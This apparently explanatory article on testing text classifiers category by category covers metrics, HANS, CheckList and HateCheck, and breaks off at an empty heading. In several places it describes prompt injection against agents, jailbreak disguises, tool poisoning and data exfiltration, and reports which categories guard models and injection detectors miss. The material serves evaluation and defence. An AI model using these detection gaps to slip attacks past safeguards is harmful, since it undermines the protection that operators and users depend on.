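# Testing text classifiers category by category: edge-case suites and per-category detection rates

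## What a text classifier does and what its average score leaves out

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a class. Spam filters are a familiar example. *Text Classification Algorithms*, a survey by Kowsari, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2019), describes how developers build a classifier by turning texts with known classes into lists of numbers, fitting a statistical model to those numbers, and then checking the model on other texts. Classifiers used for protection usually need only two classes, attack (or harmful) and benign. The result can keep a comment off a page or a request from reaching a chatbot.

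A hate-speech filter does this work on comment pages and social networks. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Perspective, a free and widely used filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, covers more than hate speech. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, its main score is for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion, with further scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, so published results about it now describe a product that is being discontinued.

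A guard model is a text classifier that checks for harmful requests going into a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, or harmful answers coming out. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were small classifiers trained by their makers for this job, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and others were general language models that the testers asked to classify the text. Guard models also need to detect jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded or disguised so that a model's safeguards do not recognise them.

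Another kind of text classifier detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. Prompt injection matters most for agents, language models that read email, open web pages and operate other software, because strangers write much of what an agent reads. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) studied small classifiers that screen everything a tool returns before the agent sees it. One of them, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the top of the scale. If the operator drops flagged messages, the agent would fail that task even though there was no attack.

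Guard models and injection detectors are easy to confuse, but they are not substitutes. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a trial of both on documents that a system fetches to answer a user's question. A small version of Llama Guard flagged 43.7% of the malicious texts and 45.9% of the benign ones, about as well as random guessing would do. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, built for injections, flagged 90.0% of the malicious texts but also 69.0% of the benign ones. Ordinary how-to text is full of instructions, and a detector that isn't given the user's question has little basis for distinguishing them from injected commands.

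### From a score to a verdict

Most of these classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1, and the program flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Talk, a program for running comment sections, used a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's toxicity score, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored higher, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and a rewrite that still scored too high went to a human moderator. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), on a guard model, discusses thresholds as far apart as 0.03 and 0.50, so any figure about a classifier applies only at the threshold used to measure it.

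With two classes and two verdicts, four things can happen. The classifier flags an attack (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN); it flags a benign text (a false positive, FP) or lets it through (a true negative, TN). The usual metrics are all built from these counts or from the scores behind them:

- Accuracy is the share of all texts that get the right verdict, (TP + TN) / all texts.
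- The detection rate, also known as recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and it falls close to the worse of the two when they are far apart.
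- ROC-AUC, as Google's *Classification* explains it, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, whatever the threshold.

Accuracy is the least trustworthy of these scores when attacks are rare. Google points out that if attacks make up 1% of the texts, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate and useless. Real data can be even more lopsided. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses the records of a public Microsoft challenge in which contestants sent hostile emails to an AI assistant. Only 0.814% of the entries in the first phase, and 0.337% in the second, achieved everything the attacker wanted. A program that predicted failure for every email would be more than 99% accurate without identifying one successful attack.

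### What a held-out test set measures

Developers normally measure a classifier on a held-out test set, which is data from the same source as the training data, kept back for testing. A good result there means the classifier will do well on similar data, but it may do worse on data from other sources. Fomin (2026) measured this difference in *When Benchmarks Lie* by training simple classifiers on the internal activations of a language model, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. The ROC-AUC was 0.997 on held-out data from familiar sources. When he left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest, tested on the missing one and pooled the results, it fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a random attack below a random benign text therefore rose from 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000.

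Part of the reason may be that many of these datasets contain only attacks or only benign text. A classifier that recognises the source (office emails from Enron, say) can label the text correctly without detecting an attack, and a program Fomin trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. This explanation is less certain than the gap itself, and Fomin is cautious about it, because the score barely changed when he removed the dataset-specific features he had identified.

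Public benchmarks can become something like held-out sets without anyone intending it. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign texts, then counted the injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

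### The overall detection rate is a weighted mean

Choosing a better source of data does not settle what the average over it means. Suppose that a test contains several kinds of attack, with $n_c$ attacks of kind $c$ out of $n$ in total, and that the classifier catches a share $d_c$ of each kind. The overall detection rate is then

$$D = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\, d_c$$

The average score weights each kind of attack by its share of the attacks in the test. Whoever assembled the test set those weights, often unintentionally.

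For example, a hypothetical test has 10,000 texts, of which 9,000 are benign, 900 are type A attacks and 100 are type B attacks.

| Texts | Number | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Attacks of type A | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Attacks of type B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Accuracy is 9,802 out of 10,000, or 98.0%. The overall detection rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 10% = 89.2%. Precision is 90.8% and F1 is 90.0%. The classifier misses nine in ten attacks of type B, even though all four of these scores look respectable.

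If the test instead has 500 attacks of each type, the overall detection rate drops to 54%, even though the classifier is the same. A vendor could get 97% just by cutting type B to one attack in a hundred.

Real classifiers can also have gaps this large. Fomin found that Llama Guard, at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of injections hidden in data that an agent reads. On a test made up half of plain requests and half of jailbreaks, it would catch about 63% overall, which is far from its rate on either category.

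*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports the size of each category alongside its detection rate, so readers can recalculate the overall rate. (The protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to tools.) One version of the defence caught 52.5% of 1,780 "semantic attacks", 59.9% of 1,116 "tool poisoning" cases, 91.5% of 424 "data exfiltration" cases and 84.2% of 158 "prompt injections", and it missed the only case of "tool shadowing". Weighted by category size, the overall rate is 61%, because the two largest categories contain 83% of the attacks and have the lowest rates apart from tool shadowing.

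A user of the classifier needs the detection rate for each category. Averaging these rates, which Kowsari and colleagues call macro-averaging, gives every category the same weight. This is just as arbitrary as micro-averaging, which gives every document the same weight. On the same data, the macro-average is 58% with the lone tool-shadowing case and 72% without it, so a single missed text lowers the average by 14 points.

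### Categories of topic and categories of technique

An attack category is a group of attacks that share a topic or technique and that testers score together. A category suite is a set of test cases sorted into such categories, each with its own score. Each test case consists of a text and its gold label, the answer that the test's makers consider correct. HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, is a category suite for hate speech.

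Test suites rely heavily on edge cases, which are inputs close to the boundary between two classes. A small change in the wording of such an input can change its correct label. For example, asking how to kill a frozen program is harmless, but replacing "a frozen program" with "a neighbour" makes the request harmful. A small change can also cause the classifier to mislabel an input whose correct label hasn't changed, as when someone misspells the only word that marked a message as a threat.

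A category can be a topic or a technique, and published lists of categories often conflate the two. Every attack has both. The topic is what the text is about, such as weapons, self-harm or fraud. The technique is how the writer expresses it, such as in plain words, in code, in a language that few models handle well, or as a line in a play.

BELLS-O separates the topic of a harmful request from the technique used to disguise it. Waibl and colleagues sort harm into 11 topics and jailbreaks into 13 techniques, and they built the jailbreak set by rewriting plain requests from the topic set. They took 720 of these requests, 620 harmful and 100 benign, and aimed for nine disguised versions of each, which gave them 6,406 texts after some translations failed. If a guard model catches a plain request but misses the same request in code, the topic cannot explain the miss. A suite of plain requests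 sorted only by topic would not reveal this weakness. The jailbreak set leaves out hate speech because those examples are mostly statements, with no request to disguise. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) presents an earlier version of the benchmark, which already had separate axes for the severity of the harm and the sophistication of the disguise.

Some classifiers have the same division built in. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with one output for the harm category and another for the jailbreak strategy. The harm output applies to both users' prompts and the language model's answers, while the strategy output applies only to the prompts. This makes sense because an answer can be about weapons, but it isn't an attempt to bypass a safeguard.

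In prompt injection, the closest equivalent to a topic is the attacker's goal. Liu, following BIPIA, separates injections that make an agent do something consequential, such as sending money, from those that set it an unrelated task and those that distort its answer to the user's own question. Any of these can be worded in any way. The audit of the Model Context Protocol defence mixes goals with methods: "data exfiltration" is a goal, while "tool poisoning" is a method that plants text in a tool's description. A poisoned tool that leaks files belongs under both. The audit took its labels from its source collections and did not define them itself, so it is hard to know why the defence scored 91.5% on exfiltration but only 59.9% on poisoning. The goal may have been easy to spot, or those attacks may have used blunter wording. HateCheck avoids this problem by sorting cases by form of expression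 and recording the targeted group as a second label.

Separate rates for well-defined categories are only one kind of evidence, and people who test classifiers disagree about what would show that one works. Some rely on category suites, with a separate score for each kind of attack and for the harmless texts that most resemble it. Others want samples of real traffic, because only real traffic has messages in the form and proportions that the classifier will process in use. Still others want tests that keep changing, because attackers adapt to a defence and a fixed set of cases eventually ends up in somebody's training data.

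## The case for testing category by category

Category suites are useful because a classifier can learn an unintended rule and still score well on held-out data. Training adjusts the model to label as many training examples correctly as it can, whether or not it does so by the intended rule. A shortcut that works on most of the training data will work about as well on held-out data, because both have the same quirks. To find out which rule the model has learned, a tester needs cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

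Researchers developed this argument on natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The usual dataset is MNLI, which contains several hundred thousand such pairs. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, and their writing habits left patterns that a model can exploit.

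### Shortcuts in sentence inference

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted samples of a strong model's errors by apparent cause. In the main sample, 29% involved misleading word overlap between the two sentences, 13% involved words such as "not", and 26% had no obvious cause. They then generated large test sets for six of the causes. Two sets test competence, one with opposites and the other with numbers. Three add distractions, and one adds spelling errors.

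The distraction tests add a statement that is always true to one sentence in a pair. This can't change the relation between the two sentences, so the original gold label still holds. When Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the held-out set, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2%. With "and false is not true", it fell to 39.5%. On pairs whose sentences were identical except for one word replaced by its opposite, where the answer should be contradiction, the model scored 15.1%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

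The name of a failed category can still mislead about the cause. If negation words were the problem, the "not" in the second phrase should have pushed the models towards contradiction. Instead, they wrongly answered "neutral" more often. Naik and colleagues suspect that the extra words mattered more than the negation, because they made the two sentences look less alike.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) first guessed the shortcuts and then built a test set, HANS, to expose them. The broadest shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. A model that uses it will wrongly label "The doctors visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctors". Two narrower versions apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete clause or phrase within it. With the last of these,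 a model will wrongly label "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as entailing "The artist slept".

All three shortcuts usually give the right answer on MNLI. In its training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time it applies. Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model can handle those with a second shortcut that answers "contradiction" whenever this pattern appears.

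The held-out score doesn't reveal the problem because the exceptions are so rare. They make up 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.07%. At the same rate, the usual held-out set of 9,815 pairs would contain six or seven. A model could get all of them wrong and its score would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model. All four were nearly perfect where the shortcuts work, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the shortcuts fail. Random guessing between HANS's two labels would score 50%. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

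HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. On a sample of HANS, 95 crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcuts that explain the models' mistakes can't explain theirs.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, the models generally did very well on HANS, so their design wasn't the main obstacle either. BERT's score on the ordinary MNLI test went from 84.1% to 84.4%. By that score, there is almost no difference between the version that fails HANS and the one that passes it.

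### A hundred runs of one model

The BERT figures on HANS came from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the outcome depends on chance. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

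On held-out data, the 100 models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, accuracy was also fairly stable in most categories, but it varied widely on cases that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", paired with the false conclusion that the doctors saw the manager, it ranged from 4% to 76%. The 0% in the original HANS study was therefore at the bottom of BERT's range, and a luckier run of the same model would have scored much higher.

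This can happen because training minimises the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is on the training examples. A large network has many settings of its weights with almost the same low loss. Some settings amount to a rule that uses word order, and others to something close to word matching. Very few training examples separate the two, so the loss hardly favours either, and small chance differences determine where training ends up. McCoy and colleagues offer this as the likely explanation, and later work supports it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 models, those that did relatively well on the word-overlap cases and those that failed occupy separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

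A category result applies only to the trained model that was tested. A developer can retrain on the same data, get the same held-out score and still end up with different weaknesses. The experiment used one older model on one task, so the spread between retrained models may be a different size in a modern guard model, but the held-out score would not reveal any spread that did exist.

### CheckList

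Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned one-off diagnostic sets like these into a general procedure called CheckList. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check a program's functions one at a time by comparing inputs with outputs, without looking at the code. CheckList doesn't require access to a model's training data or internals, so it also works on proprietary products.

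CheckList organises tests in a matrix. Its rows are capabilities, which are things a model must handle to do its task. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and opposites, robustness to typos, named entities, fairness, order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who does what to whom, and logical consistency. They advise testers to add any others their task needs. The columns are three types of test, and each cell can hold several tests or none. The examples below come from sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as positive, negative or neutral, and the failure rates are for Google's commercial service.

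- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with gold labels, all aimed at one behaviour. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the flight" and every other combination of its fillers. A case fails if the model's label differs from the gold label. Google's service failed 76.4% of these cases.
- An invariance test changes a text in a way that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline. A case fails if the model's label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 20.8%.
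- A directional expectation test changes a text in a way that should have a known effect. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, its sentiment shouldn't become more positive. A case fails if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6%.

The failure rate is the fraction of cases that fail. For a minimum functionality test of only attacks, it equals one minus the detection rate, and for a test of only benign texts, it is the false-positive rate. A table of per-category detection rates is therefore a column of the CheckList matrix.

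The tests in the other two columns compare a model's outputs with each other, so testers can run them on real, unlabelled text. But a program that calls every text neutral passes every invariance test, and so does a filter that misses an attack in both versions. The 0.1 margin also allows some changes that matter to a filter. If a score moves from 0.47 to 0.53, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 reverses its verdict, but CheckList doesn't count this as a failure.

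Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained by them on movie reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates as percentages.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements ("The company is Australian.") | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
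| Swap two neighbouring letters (invariance) | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a person's name (invariance) | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Question with the answer "no" ("Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No.") | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

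Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the table exaggerates how often these services failed in general. A rate near 100% may also reflect a single sentence pattern repeated with different words. BERT and RoBERTa fail the neutral statements because their training data had no neutral class. Still, the three services were commercial products, and a customer who wanted to sort complaints from praise would probably not have expected all of them to fail on sentences ending in "but it wasn't".

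Purpose-written tests can also reveal failures that scoring a category's held-out examples separately would miss. Ribeiro and colleagues scored BERT and RoBERTa on the 18% of held-out movie reviews that contain a negation. BERT scored 91.5% on these reviews and 92.7% overall, while RoBERTa scored 93.9% and 94.8%. Yet both models failed simple negation tests. Presumably most reviews that contain a "not" also contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, which a purpose-written case can leave out.

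On a second task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, two models with nearly equal average accuracy failed at very different rates on specific kinds of questions. BERT scored 91.1% on the benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%, both above human accuracy. When two questions differed only in "before" and "after", BERT wrongly treated 98.0% of the pairs as duplicates and RoBERTa 34.4%. When the questions asked about someone's life before and after becoming something, BERT failed every pair and RoBERTa none.

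#### Do people find more faults this way?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried their fault-finding method with two groups of people who hadn't invented it. The first was the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had benchmarks for topics such as negation and added examples whenever customers reported errors. In a session of about five hours, the team thought up roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. It found many faults that it hadn't known about, including in categories that its benchmarks already covered. This favourable account comes from the method's inventors, who helped to implement the tests and don't say how many faults the team found.

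The other trial was an experiment in which eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. One third got no guidance, one third got short descriptions of the capabilities, and one third got both the descriptions and tools for making templates. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests and afterwards rated the severity of each fault from 1 to 5. The averages per person were as follows.

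| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which raised the average number of serious faults found from 2.2 to 5.5. Adding templates produced about forty times as many cases per test but raised the average by less than one more fault, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. The increase from the list is large enough to take seriously, and it is direct evidence for working by category, because people without a list kept returning to the same few kinds of test. The participants rated severity themselves, but a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals.

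### Behavioural tests on large language models

These failure rates are out of date, since the models date from 2020 or earlier. CheckList-style tests apply unchanged to general language models used as classifiers, and recent tests still find categories where classifiers fail.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports errors by category on HateCheck, the hate-speech suite, for three openly available models, none of them current. The models worked from a definition of hate speech, without training examples. Llama-3 misjudged only 5.9% of the hateful messages that used digits or symbols for letters, but 93.75% of the messages that quoted hate speech to condemn it. This was also the worst category for Mistral (76.63%) and Flan-T5 (84.81%).

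Recent papers apply the same kind of test to newer systems. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four commercial models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash, with 2,046 pairs of HateCheck cases. The change of wording should reverse the label in 600 pairs and leave it unchanged in the other 1,446, so the two sets are effectively directional and invariance tests. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) reports a separate accuracy for each type of expression across twelve language models, in languages that include Tamil and Indonesian.

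Negation, the category on which the commercial services of 2019 did worst, is still a problem in some form. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares answers to paired prompts that differ only in a negation, and finds that even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 struggle. The models tend to favour a particular answer under negation, and they make more errors when the negation rules that answer out. The experiment tests answers that models write, so it does not provide a failure rate for classification.

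Writing the tests is itself error-prone. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and reported a variety of linguistic faults, starting from only 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. One example in their negation test changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding a penguin in Miami, and the model passes only if its answer flips. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that correctly says no both times would fail. Testers should therefore check the cases before attributing a high failure rate to the model.

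### What a pass proves

A failure on a valid test case proves that a classifier has a weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it has none. All three commercial services correctly called sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT always gave a negative verdict when the sentence described someone as black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and a positive one for Asian or straight. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed these tests, conclude only that the commercial services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". They also list problems that CheckList can't address directly, including wrong labels in the data and worst-case security failures. The security limitation matters a great deal for attack classifiers, because attackers will look for wording that the testers didn't try.

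A classifier that passes a test for one weakness may still have that weakness when the wording changes. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network on copies of the training data with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the stress test that adds the same phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary held-out data. But the network had learned to ignore only that phrase, and its accuracy fell to 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red".

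HANS produced a similar result. McCoy and colleagues added most of its sentence types to BERT's training data and held out a few for testing. BERT handled some of the held-out types well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that imply their hypothesis. The added data included many passive sentences that don't imply theirs, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, rejecting all passive sentences.

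*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for diagnosing failures, describes a common procedure in which researchers continue training a model on part of the stress test it failed. If the score recovers, they blame gaps in the original training data, and if it doesn't, they blame the model itself. But a recovered score can also mean that the model has memorised the test's phrasing, so a developer who trains on a failed category needs new cases in different wording to tell whether the weakness has gone.

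## How a category suite is built, with HateCheck as the example

A failed test counts against a classifier only if the test case is sound, so most of the work in building a category suite is deciding what to test and checking the cases. HateCheck, the hate-speech suite by Röttger and colleagues, is a good example because it documents each step, including the discarded cases.

### Choosing what to test

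HateCheck began with a list of 59 "functionalities", narrow things that a hate-speech classifier should get right, such as flagging a threat against a group or letting through a swear word that isn't aimed at anyone. Some came from published taxonomies of abuse and earlier papers on classifier errors. Others came from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few interviewees had a technical background, but they dealt with moderation systems at work, and most had been targets of online hate themselves.

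The interviewers asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system could do. Several people complained that filters flag counter-speech, where somebody quotes a hateful message to criticise it. Röttger and colleagues turned this complaint into two tests. The CheckList experiment showed the value of working from a list, and interviews are a way to get a list that fits the task.

Two rules then reduced the 59 candidates to 29. For practical reasons, every case had to be a single English text that makes sense without images or a surrounding conversation. Every case also needed a clear gold label. The second rule excluded humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. Requiring clear labels makes errors easy to interpret, but it also leaves out some of the hardest decisions moderators face, so a perfect score on HateCheck would not show how well a classifier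 handles them.

Of the 29 tests, 18 contain only hateful cases and 11 contain only benign ones. Each covers one form of expression. Slurs and profanity, for example, have separate tests, and Röttger and colleagues tried not to mix the two in any case so that they could trace a failure to one cause. As a result, HateCheck doesn't test combinations, such as a slur with a swear word, which are common in real abuse.

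### Writing and checking the cases

The benign cases are hateful ones changed as little as possible to make them benign. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Two nearly identical texts with opposite gold labels form a contrast pair. A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will give both sentences the same label and get one wrong.

Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which Röttger and colleagues filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually, for 3,901 in total. The average case is about nine words long. The second label, which identifies the targeted group, lets a tester compare groups on otherwise identical sentences.

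Ten trained annotators then labelled the cases, five to each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 3,879 cases, or 99.4%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.93. The annotators could also mark a case as unrealistic, and no case got more than one such mark. Agreement was this high partly because topics on which people disagree had already been dropped. The agreement shows that the cases are clear, but not that they resemble what people post.

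Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 disputed cases and every other case from the same templates, 173 in total, leaving 3,728. Removing only the disputed cases would have left some groups with fewer cases than others. The rule is also worth copying in other suites because cases from one template share their wording, so a problem with one may well affect the rest.

### What HateCheck found in 2020 and 2021

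Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers. Two were BERT models that they trained on different collections of tweets, only 5.8% and 5.0% of which were hateful. The other two were commercial services: Perspective, tested in December 2020 with a threshold of 0.5 on its identity attack score, and Two Hat's SiftNinja, tested in January 2021.

On held-out tweets, the BERT models had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful tweets and for the rest. These scores show that the models make errors, but not which kinds of text they get wrong. On negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", the two models were right only 12.8% and 12.0% of the time.

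| Share correct (%) | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful cases (2,563) | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Benign cases (1,165) | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All cases (3,728) | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

A program that flagged every text would score 68.8% on HateCheck, because 68.8% of the cases are hateful. Both BERT models scored lower, and Perspective scored only eight points higher. SiftNinja was right on 96.2% of negated hate, which is benign. This was by far the best result of the four, but only because SiftNinja flagged very few texts of any kind, including just 9.0% of the hateful cases. Its score on a benign test is therefore misleading without its detection rate on hateful cases.

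#### The keyword rule

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely partly on keywords. The results aren't enough to determine the exact rule, but many of them fit a simple one that flags any text containing both the name of a protected group and a hostile word or phrase. The table compares the predictions of this hypothetical rule with the accuracy of the three classifiers that flagged enough texts for a useful comparison.

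| Test | Correct verdict | Rule's verdict | First BERT (%) | Second BERT (%) | Perspective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | flag | flag | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| Harmless profanity | pass | pass | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Abuse of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower.") | pass | pass | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| Negated hate | pass | flag | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | pass | flag | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
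| Hate mentioned in order to condemn it | pass | flag | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Neutral statement about a group | pass | pass | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Praise for a group | pass | pass | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |

Perspective does well in most rows where the rule is right and very badly where the rule is wrong. Negation is the clearest example. Perspective flagged 96.4% of the sentences in which negation makes the statement hateful ("[group] lives do not matter") and 96.2% of those in which negation makes it harmless. The negation apparently had almost no effect on its output.

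The last two rows don't fit. Perspective flagged 46% of sentences such as "I love [group]", and the first BERT model flagged nearly 80% of both praise and neutral statements. The group's name was often enough to trigger a flag. A likely cause is that some group names appear more often in toxic training comments than in harmless ones, as earlier work cited in *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) demonstrated.

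Röttger and colleagues interpret the good results on profanity as a sign that the classifiers can distinguish harmful from harmless swearing. This may credit the classifiers with too much. The harmless swearing in HateCheck doesn't target a protected group, so the keyword rule also gets both profanity tests right. Test cases that use a swear word in enthusiastic praise of a protected group would show whether the classifiers make the distinction or only follow the keyword rule.

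Perspective's classification of slurs seems to depend on the particular word. It was right on only 28.4% of cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. It failed every case for three of the five slurs in this test, but was right on 11 of 15 cases for a fourth.

Comparing results by targeted group revealed another weakness. On template sentences that differed only in the group's name, the first BERT model was right 34.9% of the time for women and between 69.1% and 73.9% of the time for the other six groups. The second did worst on disabled people, at 37.1%. The two models have the same design, so the difference presumably comes from the tweets they were trained on. Perspective's accuracy ranged only from 79.6% to 80.8% across the groups.

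All these figures are now historical. Perspective is in its last months, and according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* site, Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February and won't help customers move directly to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the consequences for research that used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun HateCheck on it to see whether its 2020 weaknesses were fixed. The newer HateCheck experiments described in the previous section used general language models, so they don't show how today's dedicated moderation services would score.

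### Producing more cases

Writing cases by hand is slow, and people who build suites have tried several ways to speed it up. The easiest is to use a script to alter cases whose labels people have already checked. This works particularly well for spelling changes. HateCheck has five spelling tests, for swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, extra spaces and digits in place of letters. These tests were difficult for the BERT models, which caught 48.0% and 43.9% of the hateful messages with digits, and easier for Perspective, which caught 68.2%.

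Waibl and colleagues used Python scripts for most of the letter and symbol disguises in their jailbreak set. Some categories contain several variants. The encoding category, for example, rotates through three ways of rewriting letters, so its detection rate is an average across the three.

A script that alters test cases can also change the correct label without anyone noticing. Deleting one letter turns "friend" into "fiend", and a script that deletes letters at random will sometimes turn a compliment into an insult or make the text unreadable. The altered cases need checking too, though a sample may be enough if the script is simple.

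#### Cases written by language models

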